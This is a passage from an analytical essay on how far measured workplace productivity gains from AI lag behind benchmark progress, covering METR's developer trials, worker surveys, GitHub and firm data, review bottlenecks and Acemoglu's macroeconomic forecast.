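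The 95% confidence interval for the 19% slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it only just excludes no effect. A method that accounts for chance in which developers took part gave a somewhat wider interval. The estimate hardly depends on how Becker and colleagues measured time. On the tasks with usable recordings, they found a slowdown of 25% using the length of the recordings and 24% using the developers' own reports.

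Before the experiment, the developers expected AI to cut their task time by 24%. Afterward, they believed the reduction had been 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers were wrong about the average, but they had some idea which tasks suited AI. There was no slowdown on tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. This knowledge becomes important in the second round.

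### The repeat

METR started a second round in August 2025, two months after the first round's data end. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The data cover more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 from the first round and 47 new ones. METR used the same method as before, randomly deciding whether AI was allowed on each task after the developer had described it.

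| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Repeat, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

Both intervals in the repeat include zero, so neither group's result by itself shows that AI made developers faster. There is stronger evidence that AI's effect changed between the two rounds. Based on the point estimates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it in the first round and 82 in the second, a drop of about 31%. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that drop is roughly 5% to 50%.

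This comparison isn't quite fair, because the 19% comes from all 16 original developers and the −18% from the 10 who came back. If those ten also did better than the rest in the first round, the real change is smaller. METR has published both datasets, so it should be possible to compare the same ten developers' results across the two rounds.

The results are also easy to misread. METR wrote that it estimated "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. A reader could instead take a negative speedup to mean a slowdown, and conclude that developers had gone from 19% slower to 18% slower. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, probably misread the figure this way when it described the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged".

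Others made the opposite mistake and presented the repeat as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) responds to their posts in *METR's developer productivity research*. The posts had the direction right, but they treated a result from ten developers as the finding of the whole experiment. The confidence interval for that result includes zero, and METR itself considers the experiment unreliable.

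### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR distrusts the second round mainly because of who and what it left out. METR (2026) found it harder to recruit and keep developers, because a growing share didn't want to do half their work without AI. In the first round, nobody raised this during recruitment, and only one developer said afterwards that they would be unlikely to take part again for that reason.

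In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who took part said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would have taken 20 hours by hand.

If the missing developers and tasks are the ones where AI helps most, the measured saving is too small. Suppose that AI saves 5% of the time on the 80% of work that developers submit, and half the time on the 20% they hold back. Suppose also that one developer in five declines to take part, and that AI saves these developers half their time on everything.

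| What the average covers | Change in task time |
|---|---|
| Submitted tasks of the developers who took part | −5% |
| All tasks of the developers who took part | −14% |
| All tasks of all developers | −21% |

The experiment would produce the estimate in the first row. The random assignment would be fair and the estimate would be correct for the tasks included, but the saving across all work would be four times as large.

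This assumes that developers who refuse to work without AI are faster with it, and the first round gives some reason to doubt that. People avoid working without AI because they expect it to save them time, but developers in the first round expected that and were slower. People may also find working with AI more pleasant. Some developers in the first round said that it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor afterwards. A developer who refuses to give up AI because it makes the work less tiring might not be any faster with it, in which case losing that developer from the study wouldn't hide a gain.

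Developers' refusals to submit some tasks can bias the result even if they misjudge AI's average effect, as long as they are somewhat right about which tasks it helps with more. In the first round they were, so the withheld tasks would probably have shown larger time savings than the submitted ones. There is less reason to think the missing developers would also have shown larger savings, since nobody has measured how fast they work with and without AI.

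### Pay, parallel agents and abandoned tasks

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but the pay cut probably contributed. If METR had offered $150 again, some of the people who declined might have agreed. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how much better the tools had become.

Agents also made time harder to measure. During 2025 many open-source developers took up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can run while the developer does something else. If a developer starts an agent on one task, works on another for an hour, and then spends 10 minutes checking the agent's work, they could report either 10 or 70 minutes for the first task. Some developers told METR that they found it hard to report their time. The data understate the time saved if developers tended to report the whole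 period, and overstate it if they left out time spent switching between tasks. METR considers this problem less severe than the missing developers and tasks, but it makes the reported times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This probably also hides gains from AI. If developers give up on tasks that are going badly, the no-AI tasks they finish are the ones that went well, so working without AI looks faster than it was. In the first round, by contrast, developers failed to complete about as many tasks with AI (six) as without it (seven).

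Two further problems make the result harder to interpret, though neither clearly biases it in one direction. Some developers said the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Some also chose different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, so the tasks in the study may not resemble their other work.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true gain for these developers. The true gain does seem likely to be higher than the estimate, but "lower bound" is a little strong because the intervals are so wide and running several agents at once could affect the estimate in either direction. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more confident, stating that the new data suggest more recent models cause "material acceleration", while the full account describes the same data as only very weak evidence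 about how much the speed-up has grown.

### Why better tools make the experiment harder

Refusals like these become a bigger problem as the tools improve. Any experiment that compares AI with no AI needs participants who agree to work without it. The more useful the tool is, the more they lose by agreeing, and those who would lose the most are the most likely to refuse. As a result, even an experiment on the latest model can understate how much the model helps people at work.

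This problem is separate from the vintage lag. The repeat began in August 2025 and METR reported it six months later, which is quick for an experiment of this kind. Correcting the result for the age of the tools would therefore change it only slightly, and would still miss any gains that went unmeasured because people declined to take part.

People's reluctance to work without AI also distorts comparisons over time. When hardly anyone minds working without it, an experiment includes nearly all of the gains from AI. A few years later, the gains may be much larger, but more of them come from tasks that people won't submit to the experiment. A series of such experiments would therefore show slower progress than took place, even if researchers published each one immediately.

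Paying developers to work without AI is also expensive. At $50 an hour, METR would pay the developer with the 20-hour task $1,000 to do it without AI and $100 to do it with AI. METR expects randomised trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. With a fixed budget, researchers would have to run smaller experiments or use shorter tasks. Shorter tasks may leave out some of the work where agents save the most time.

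Employers could prevent individual refusals by requiring staff to take part, but they have their own reasons not to. Microsoft cut its Copilot trial short even in 2023, with a much weaker tool.

### How large could the hidden gain be?

METR's public data allow a rough check. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) looked at how the effect varied among the tasks and developers in the repeat, and estimated the change in task time for the whole sample at −6%.

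On tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, the change was −12%, compared with −5% on the others. Tasks with high expected savings also did better in the first round. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting because it gave a larger difference. It also doesn't report how uncertain the figures are, so the contrast deserves only modest weight. For the developer with the largest estimated gain, the change was −25%.

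TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the highest gains in the data. That brought the overall change to about −20%. TFD says this can't correct for the selection, because no one has data on the missing work. The people who refused may also gain more than anyone who took part, in which case even this estimate would understate the gains.

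The overall time saving has limits that don't depend on what the missing work looks like. These calculations measure all work by the time it would take without AI, and assume that AI saved 6% on the part in the study. If a quarter of the work is missing, the overall saving can't be more than about 30%, even if the missing work took no time with AI. If half is missing, AI would have to save 54% on that half to reach 30% overall, which isn't absurd for agents on tasks that suit them.

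The share of missing work makes a large difference, and METR's description doesn't establish it. METR judges that the selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the withheld tasks may be long ones. A developer who submits nine two-hour tasks and holds back one 20-hour task has withheld a tenth of the tasks but more than half of the work.

### How much of the change comes from newer models?

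Less than a year separates the two rounds, but a lot changed besides the models.

| What changed | First round | Repeat | Likely effect on the measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Tools of August 2025 and later | Larger saving |
| Software around the model | Mostly Cursor | Wider use of agents such as Claude Code and Codex | Larger saving, but less reliable times |
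| Practice | 44% had used Cursor before | Several more months with AI for many | Perhaps a larger saving |
| Projects | Large and mature | For new developers, a wider range with some smaller and newer projects | Larger saving, if size and age were part of the problem |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour | Smaller saving, through more refusals |
| Refusals and withheld tasks | Few signs | Common | Smaller saving |

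The models had improved. GPT-5, released the month the repeat began, scores 8 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Epoch Capabilities Index and has a time horizon nearly three times as long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 came out during the repeat.

The new agents came with software that let models work longer without supervision. A developer who moved from Cursor with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Code with a newer model changed both the software and the model at once, so the repeat experiment can't separate their effects. The two are also hard to separate in practice, since software that lets a model work alone for an hour is of little use if the model makes a serious mistake every few minutes.

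There is little evidence on whether practice with AI tools makes developers faster. In the first round, developers didn't get noticeably faster with AI over their first 50 hours of using Cursor. The one developer known to have more experience than that worked faster with AI, which led some readers to suspect that the others hadn't learned the tool yet. But a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, later told METR that they had also had over 100 hours of experience. With both developers included, the estimated time saving for experienced users falls from about 25% to roughly zero.

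With AI, task time fell by 4% among the repeat's new recruits, against 18% among the returning developers. Becker and colleagues had attributed part of the original slowdown to the size and age of the projects and to how well the developers knew them. By that reasoning, the new recruits should have gained more from AI, because their projects were more diverse and included smaller and less mature ones. The difference between the groups is well within what chance could produce, and more of the new recruits' best tasks may be missing from the data. Still, an easier mix of projects probably isn't what reversed the slowdown.

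Nobody can say with any confidence how much of the 31% fall was due to the models. In experiments that gave office workers different chatbots, newer models reduced task time by 8% a year. At that rate, they would have reduced it by only about 5% over the roughly eight months between the rounds. The rate may be too low for programmers with agents, but the rough interval for the fall also starts at 5%, so the data don't rule out a real change that small.

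The repeat shows that outsiders should no longer use the 19% slowdown to describe current tools. By late 2025, a slowdown of that size was outside the confidence interval for both groups, and most of the known problems with the data make AI look less helpful than it was. The repeat can't establish how much faster AI had made these developers.

### What developers report about themselves

Surveys avoid the refusals because respondents don't have to give up AI. In May 2026 METR published a survey, conducted between February and April, of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean a 67% cut in task time.

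In the survey, METR also asked about the value of people's work, because time savings can overstate how much AI helps. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but the researcher would never have made the chart without AI, and it may add little to the project. The median estimates of the value of people's work with AI were between 1.4 and 2 times what they could have produced without it, depending on how METR worded the question.

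These figures are far higher than any in the trials. Some of that gap could come from the lag, because most of the relevant experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later. But the age of the tools can't explain the error in METR's first round, which collected both kinds of evidence from the same people on the same tasks. The developers' beliefs in that round were about 40 percentage points too optimistic.

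Answers to one survey question suggest that people still overestimated AI's benefit a year later. Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. Developers in the first round had expected a similar gain, a 24% cut in task time, which would have made them about 1.3 times as fast, but in the experiment their speed with AI was 0.84 times their speed without it. The survey respondents were mostly different people doing different work, so they may have been right about their own gains, but their answers don't show that they were.

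METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the first experiment to distrust their impressions, or they may now distrust them too much. METR leans towards the first explanation. It also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

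The sample is another reason for caution, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. The increase in the median estimate, from 1.3 for March 2025 to 2 for March 2026, is more interesting than its level and matches the direction of the trials. But people who have read a year of news about better models would probably report an increase anyway.

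### One task, two models

METR's latest experiment doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, every participant had to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of their own working time.

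Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 had achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The two models came out less than ten months apart. Because METR set the task, participants couldn't hold back the work that suited AI best.

At face value, this effect is far larger than the 8% a year from the chatbot experiments. But the job suits AI better than most office tasks do, because an agent can try many changes, automatically measure how long the script takes to run, and keep the changes that work.

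Measuring the result in hours also magnifies small differences. On a task like this, most of the improvement may come early. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's running time by 50% in their first four hours and by only another 2 percentage points in the next four. If people with the newer model reach 52% after 4.4 hours, they are 1.8 times as fast by METR's measure, even though their script is barely better than the older-model group's was at that point. The pilot also compares two AI models, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

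## What else keeps measured gains at work below benchmark gains?

Gains at work fall short of benchmark gains mainly because AI speeds up some steps of a job much more than others, and because most people use it for only a small part of their work. These limits would remain even if a study tested the newest model and was published immediately. The age of the tested models adds to the gap. In software, where a rough estimate is possible, newer tools close about an eighth of the gap.

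### What AI could do and what it does now

Some people, such as an official planning job retraining for 2030, read field studies to learn what the best AI could do at work. Others, such as a central bank trying to explain last year's productivity figures, want to know what AI is already doing there.

Using an older model is a flaw in a study of what AI could do, but it may be the right choice for a study of what AI is doing now, because many employers also use older or cheaper models. For example, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, date the first major update of the model behind GitHub Copilot's code suggestions to November 2023, when Copilot moved to GPT-4, eight months after GPT-4's release. The programmers in the Copilot trials at Microsoft and Accenture, which ended that December, had therefore worked with much the same model as Copilot's paying customers.

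Companies can also be slow to buy new tools. Chen and Stratton (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that companies typically gather information, get security and legal approval, and run a small pilot before they buy. Some firms take much longer over this than others.

Figures on which model versions workplaces use are hard to find. A large Danish survey from late 2024 found that ChatGPT was the dominant chatbot and that employers' own chatbots were typically customised versions of it, but the product name doesn't show which model was in use. We therefore can't say how far the typical workplace is behind the frontier.

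Studies of current AI use also go out of date, but for them the date of data collection matters more than the model's release date. The Danish survey describes work in late 2024, and workplaces may use AI quite differently by December 2026.

### An hour a week in Denmark

The Danish survey is part of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a study by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard (2026). They surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could plausibly affect, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. In November and December of both 2023 and 2024, they invited 115,000 people and got about 25,000 complete responses. They linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation.

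Users in the 2024 survey reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week, according to an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). The average ranged from 0.6% for teachers whose schools didn't encourage AI use to 6.8% for marketing staff whose employers encouraged it.

Trials in some of the same occupations found gains of 15% or more. Danish users gained less partly because the typical user opened a chatbot only every third or fourth day. Even on those days, they saved only 6% to 7% of their time, less than half of what the trials found. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest this is because researchers mostly ran trials in occupations that suit AI, and because people in trials often have better support than ordinary workers.

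Outdated models can't explain this difference, because the Danes had newer ones. The trials tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and early Copilot, while ChatGPT used GPT-4o by the time of the 2024 survey. If model age were the main influence on gains at work, the survey should have found larger savings than the trials. The Danes estimated their own savings, which people often get wrong, but if they overestimated, as the developers in METR's first experiment did, the true savings were even smaller.

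Humlum and Vestergaard also found that the pay and hours of AI users and non-users changed by about the same amount from ChatGPT's release to December 2024, two years later. Their estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users earned 4% more, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out. Workplaces that encouraged AI didn't hire more or fewer people than those that didn't.

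These results are weaker evidence about productivity than they may seem. If AI raised a worker's output by 15% and the employer passed a tenth of the gain on to the worker, pay would rise by 1.5%, which is too little for the study to rule out. Hours might not change either, since 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Output per worker would have been a better measure, but the firms' financial records available to Humlum and Vestergaard ended in 2022.

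### When code has to wait for a reviewer

In software, researchers can follow the work from the first line of code to the finished product. Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, a company that helps employers track their engineering teams. The data cover 718 firms and about 300 million work events, such as code changes, completed tasks and calendar meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. They studied agents separately from coding assistants, which only suggest code or answer questions.

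| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

Chen and Stratton can rule out that agents increased finished work by more than 12%. They compare this with the 30% rise in lines of code, but the 23% rise in pull requests is probably a fairer comparison because AI tends to write longer code. When they used machine learning to predict how long each finished task would take an engineer, they found no sign that tasks had become larger, which would have hidden a gain. They also found no significant change in employment.

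The extra code got held up in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Agents made writing code faster, but colleagues still had to read it before it could go into the product.

Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

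| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases of finished software | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

Developers with all three kinds of tool made about 180% more commits but released only 30% more software. Even the increase in releases may overstate the benefit to users. The number of new apps rose by varying amounts in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't grow in any of them. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them.

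Demirer and colleagues found much larger gains than Chen and Stratton did, probably because the two studies count different people. Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had chosen to use AI, and gave an occasional programmer's percentage gain the same weight as a busy one's. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including staff who hardly used the tools. Both studies still found much larger gains in code than in finished software.

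### Why a newer model may not help

A model that writes code faster adds little if reviewers are already busy. Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the work from the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the work arriving at a stage by *A*, and the human effort there stays the same, the output of that stage is multiplied by

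[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly the stage's output initially depends on the incoming work, so if θ is 0.5, 1% more code gives 0.5% more output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra incoming work can replace human effort. If σ is zero, each piece of code needs a fixed amount of human attention. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. The next table uses that estimate and assumes θ is 0.5.

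| Code arriving at the stage | Output of the stage |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times as much | 1.11 times as much |
| 2 times | 1.21 times |
| 10 times | 1.26 times |
| Unlimited | 1.26 times |

If the current model doubles the amount of code and a newer one multiplies it by ten, output grows by only another 4%. The newer model could still score far higher on a coding benchmark.

This calculation probably understates the gains at real firms, because it holds human effort at the stage fixed. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. A newer model could also write code that needs less checking, which would help more than extra code.

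### Gains that arrive late

Some economists think the gains from AI are delayed because firms first have to reorganise around it. Suppose AI saves a firm of 100 people the work of three. In the first year, three employees spend all their time connecting the AI to the firm's systems, writing rules for its use and training colleagues. Output per worker doesn't change that year, although the firm has built something useful. The gain shows up only when those three return to their normal work. If the set-up initially takes more work than AI saves, measured productivity falls before it rises, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve.

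The Danish survey offers some support. Some workers had taken on new tasks because of AI. About 26% of these tasks involved fitting it into the workplace, and another 35% involved checking its output or making sure people used it properly. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had new work because of AI, such as spotting homework that students had written with it.

AI use was also much more common where employers supported it. When employers encouraged AI use and provided both a company chatbot and training, 93% of workers had tried AI at work and 28% used it daily, compared with 41% and 7% when employers did nothing. Time savings differed less. About 19% of users with all three kinds of support reported saving more than an hour on days when they used AI, compared with about 15% of users with none. This may be partly because encouragement brings in people who have less use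 for AI.

The J-curve is hard to test while it is happening, because a flat result fits both a delayed gain and no gain. If the gains depend on investment, firms that invested early should eventually pull ahead. By December 2024, the Danish workplaces that had invested most showed no difference in pay or employment, but two years may be too short, and Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't measure the workplaces' output. If the J-curve argument is right, publishing studies faster would not make the gains appear sooner.

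Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply a similar argument to society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so they want to know how testing itself could become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that in many areas the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, and that safety is a major reason.

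Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. Most benchmarks use checkable answers, so scores could rise quickly while AI improves slowly at the open-ended parts of a job. They cite their own tests, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by AI agents. Those rejections show that a gap exists in AI research, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing.

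### Could more autonomous AI get around the limits?

The obvious reply is that people are a bottleneck only for as long as AI can't do their part of the job. The researchers behind the GitHub study expect better AI to deal with some of the bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

Time savings could also jump when models become slightly more reliable. Suppose a job has four steps and a person spends ten minutes checking the AI's work after each one. If a new model is reliable enough to do all four steps in a row, one 15-minute check at the end could replace those 40 minutes.

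There is some evidence for this reply. Agents that work alone can submit pull requests themselves, and they raised the number of pull requests by 72%, about twice their effect on commits. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, compared with 10% for autocomplete. However, that difference is only just larger than chance would explain, and the increase varied by tool, from close to zero for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex to 29% for Claude Code.

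Newer models also seem to have increased the measured gains. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their commits fell at first, levelled off, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Developers who adopted Copilot in 2022, when its model didn't change, showed no such rise. This suggests that the new model, rather than practice, caused the increase, although the software around the model was changing too. The comparison also doesn't show whether the extra commits led to more releases.

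So far, greater autonomy has mostly moved the bottleneck to review. A pull request from an agent still needs a reviewer, and Chen and Stratton found that review slowed after the firms they studied adopted agents. The bottleneck could ease if employers came to trust AI to approve routine changes. The AI would have to make few serious mistakes, and employers would have to accept responsibility for the ones it did make.

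### What makes published gains too large

Researchers tend to study work that suits AI, such as customer support, writing and programming, which pushes published results upward. In the Danish survey, teachers, accountants and financial advisers saved about half as much time as people in the occupations that trials had covered. An average of the trial results would therefore be too high for office work in general, even if every trial were accurate.

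Journals and researchers may also prefer positive findings. Coupé and Wu corrected for this in two ways and got different estimates of how much it inflates the average gain.

In a short study, a burst of activity can look like a lasting gain. Developers' commits were up by 259% in the first week after they adopted a supervised agent, more than twice the eventual effect. Demirer and colleagues saw a first-week jump of 137% even among people who had bought GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, and that jump soon faded. People often start using a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the tool's effect by including work they would have done anyway. A randomised trial avoids that problem, but it may still measure people while the tool is new and they are unusually keen to use it.

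The measured gain also depends on what a study counts. A study of supervised agents could report a gain of 741% if it counted lines of code, or 20% if it counted releases. These factors partly offset the effect of outdated models, so a published gain from an old model doesn't necessarily understate the gain in current work.

### How much of the gap comes from the lag?

Outdated models don't explain several of the gaps between ability and results at work. Chen and Stratton compared code with finished work at the same firms over the same period. Naam compared benchmarks with staff data from OpenAI and Google for the same models. In Denmark, newer models came with smaller gains than the trials had found.

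The GitHub study allows a rough estimate because it measured two generations of tools at both ends of the process. The figures below are cumulative, so the second row includes autocomplete.

| Tools | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, 2022 | +40% | +10% |
| Autocomplete and agents, 2025 | +180% | +30% |

Suppose someone compares two figures: autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and developers with the latest tools make 180% more commits. The gap is 170 percentage points. Repeating the release study with the latest tools would raise its result from 10% to 30%, which closes 20 points, or about an eighth of the gap. The other 150 points are the difference between commits and releases for developers with the same tools.

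The share depends on what the old study measured. If it had counted commits, newer tools would have raised the result from 40% to 180%, or 140 of the 170 points, about four fifths. Both shares are correct, and they differ because better tools change the early stages of the work much more than the final result. An eighth is the more useful figure for someone who cares about finished software.

Even that figure applies only to software on public GitHub projects, with commits as a stand-in for benchmark gains. It also covers about three years of progress in tools, far more than the nine months by which the median paper in the *Frontier Lag* audit trailed the frontier. For other kinds of work, no comparable study of two generations of tools measures both the individual steps and the finished product, so no particular share is defensible.

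## How much does the lag bias an outsider's estimate of AI progress?

Office tasks would probably take about 12% less time with a current chatbot than with an eighteen-month-old one, so an outsider who treats a study of the older one as current underestimates AI modestly. The error is larger for someone who extrapolates from the trend in published results, especially if the lag is growing. But the best-known low forecast of AI's effect on the economy depends much more on its assumption that AI will affect few tasks than on the age of the models it is based on.

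### The level and the trend

Suppose AI's effect on some kind of work grows by *g* a year, and the newest published study tested a model that is *L* years old. A reader who takes that study as current sees the effect as it was *L* years ago, so

understatement of the level = g × L.

A constant lag doesn't bias an outsider's estimate of the rate of progress. Each year's newest study tests a model one year newer than the last, so the published effect also grows by *g* a year, but with a delay.

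A growing lag flattens the trend as well. If the lag grows by *w* years each year, the newest tested model advances by only 1 − *w* years in that time, so

apparent trend = g × (1 − w).

Suppose a model released today saves accountants 30% of their time, the saving grows by 5 percentage points a year, and today's lag is 1.5 years, as in the medical literature. In the last column of the table, the lag grows by 0.33 years each year, the rate Bin Tareaf and colleagues found in medical papers.

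| Date | Saving with a model released then | Newest study, constant lag | Newest study, growing lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | 15% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Today | 30% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| In 5 years | 55% | 47.5% | 39.3% |
| In 6.5 years | 62.5% | 55% | 44.3% |
| In 9.7 years | 78.5% | 71% | 55% |

Today's newest study understates the saving by 7.5 points in both cases. But if the lag is growing, the published saving has risen by 10 points in three years, while the true saving has risen by 15.

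Now suppose an official wants to know when AI will save accountants 55% of their time. The true answer is in five years. If *T* is the true number of years, someone who extrapolates from published results will get

apparent wait = (T + L) / (1 − w),

which is 6.5 years with a constant lag and about 9.7 years with a growing one. These are good forecasts of when a study will report a 55% saving, but the official wanted to know when AI would be able to provide it.

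The 9.7-year figure assumes that the lag keeps growing at the same rate until it reaches 4.7 years. That seems unlikely, since some of the past growth only reflected how new chatbots were in 2023, so the figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real workplaces. It is also sensitive to the growth rate. Among medical papers on model families that were still getting new releases in 2024 or later, the lag grew by only 0.24 years a year, which gives a wait of 8.5 years. The most pessimistic rate in the medical audit, 0.67 years a year, gives a wait of about 20 years.

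A reader can avoid both errors by dating each result to its model's release. In the growing-lag column, the newest study three years ago tested a model that was then six months old, and the newest study today tested one that is eighteen months old. The two models came out two years apart and their savings differ by 10 points, which gives the true rate of 5 points a year. Adding 1.5 years of progress, or 7.5 points, to today's published 22.5% gives the correct 30%.

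With real studies this is harder, because many papers don't name the exact model and studies also differ in their tasks and participants.

### When progress speeds up

Knowing when the tested models were released also doesn't reveal a recent change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that progress on its capabilities index sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. With a constant lag of eighteen months, the studies available to a reader in October 2025 would have covered only models from before the change. The reader could have dated every model correctly and still estimated the pace at 8 points a year, about half the true rate.

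The reader would also have corrected the level by too little, adding 12 points for the missing eighteen months when the frontier had moved by 22.5 points.

It isn't clear how far the recent speed-up in AI progress extends to gains at work. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much as progress in programming and mathematics. Much office work is hard to check, so for many jobs, an outsider who relies on studies of older models may be missing little acceleration.

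### From 12% to a factor of 32

How much an eighteen-month lag matters depends heavily on what we measure. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(18/*d*) over the lag. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 3.6 months, so the horizon would double five times, growing by a factor of about 32. The table compares this with other measures.

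| Measure | Pace of change | Missed in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken on office tasks with a chatbot | 8% less a year | 12% less time |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 15 points a year | 22.5 points |
| Time horizon, at the 2019–2025 pace | Doubles every 7 months | A factor of about 6 |
| Time horizon, at the November 2026 pace | Doubles every 3.6 months | A factor of 32 |

The slower time-horizon pace comes from METR (2026), and the 8% from the experiment that gave office workers different chatbots.

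The first and last rows can both be right, although they seem to conflict. The office tasks took less than half an hour on average. Once a model can handle tasks of that length, extending its horizon from one hour to 32 adds little, because the experiment included no 32-hour tasks. People also still have to read the instructions and check the answer. The longer horizon matters when someone can hand over several days' work at once, which the participants could not do.

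A time horizon 32 times as long therefore doesn't mean that people get 32 times as much done. Horizons may also be growing more slowly for real work than on the benchmark. Naam, a critic of forecasts based on time horizons, reports that the length of tasks AI could handle in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

The right measure depends on the reader's question. A finance ministry estimating next year's productivity needs a measure like the one in the first row, and for that purpose an eighteen-month lag is a small problem. Evidence that old is nearly useless to someone asking which projects a company could soon delegate entirely to AI.

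### How Acemoglu arrived at 0.66%

In the best-known low forecast, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years.

The method uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of GDP that the affected tasks account for, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu took both from other research:

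- About 20% of US labour tasks are exposed to AI, weighted by pay.
- Of those, AI can profitably do 23% within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of an affected task, the average of 40% from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and 14% from the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues.
- Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4%.

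Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. The labour share in the working paper was 57%, which Coupé and Wu mistook for the share of jobs exposed to generative AI. Readers could therefore think Acemoglu assumed AI would affect more than half of all jobs.

Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have clear measures of success, while other work depends more on context. He assumed that at most 73% of exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves only a quarter as much on the rest, which lowers the estimate to 0.53%.

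### Why Merali's forecast is 30 times larger

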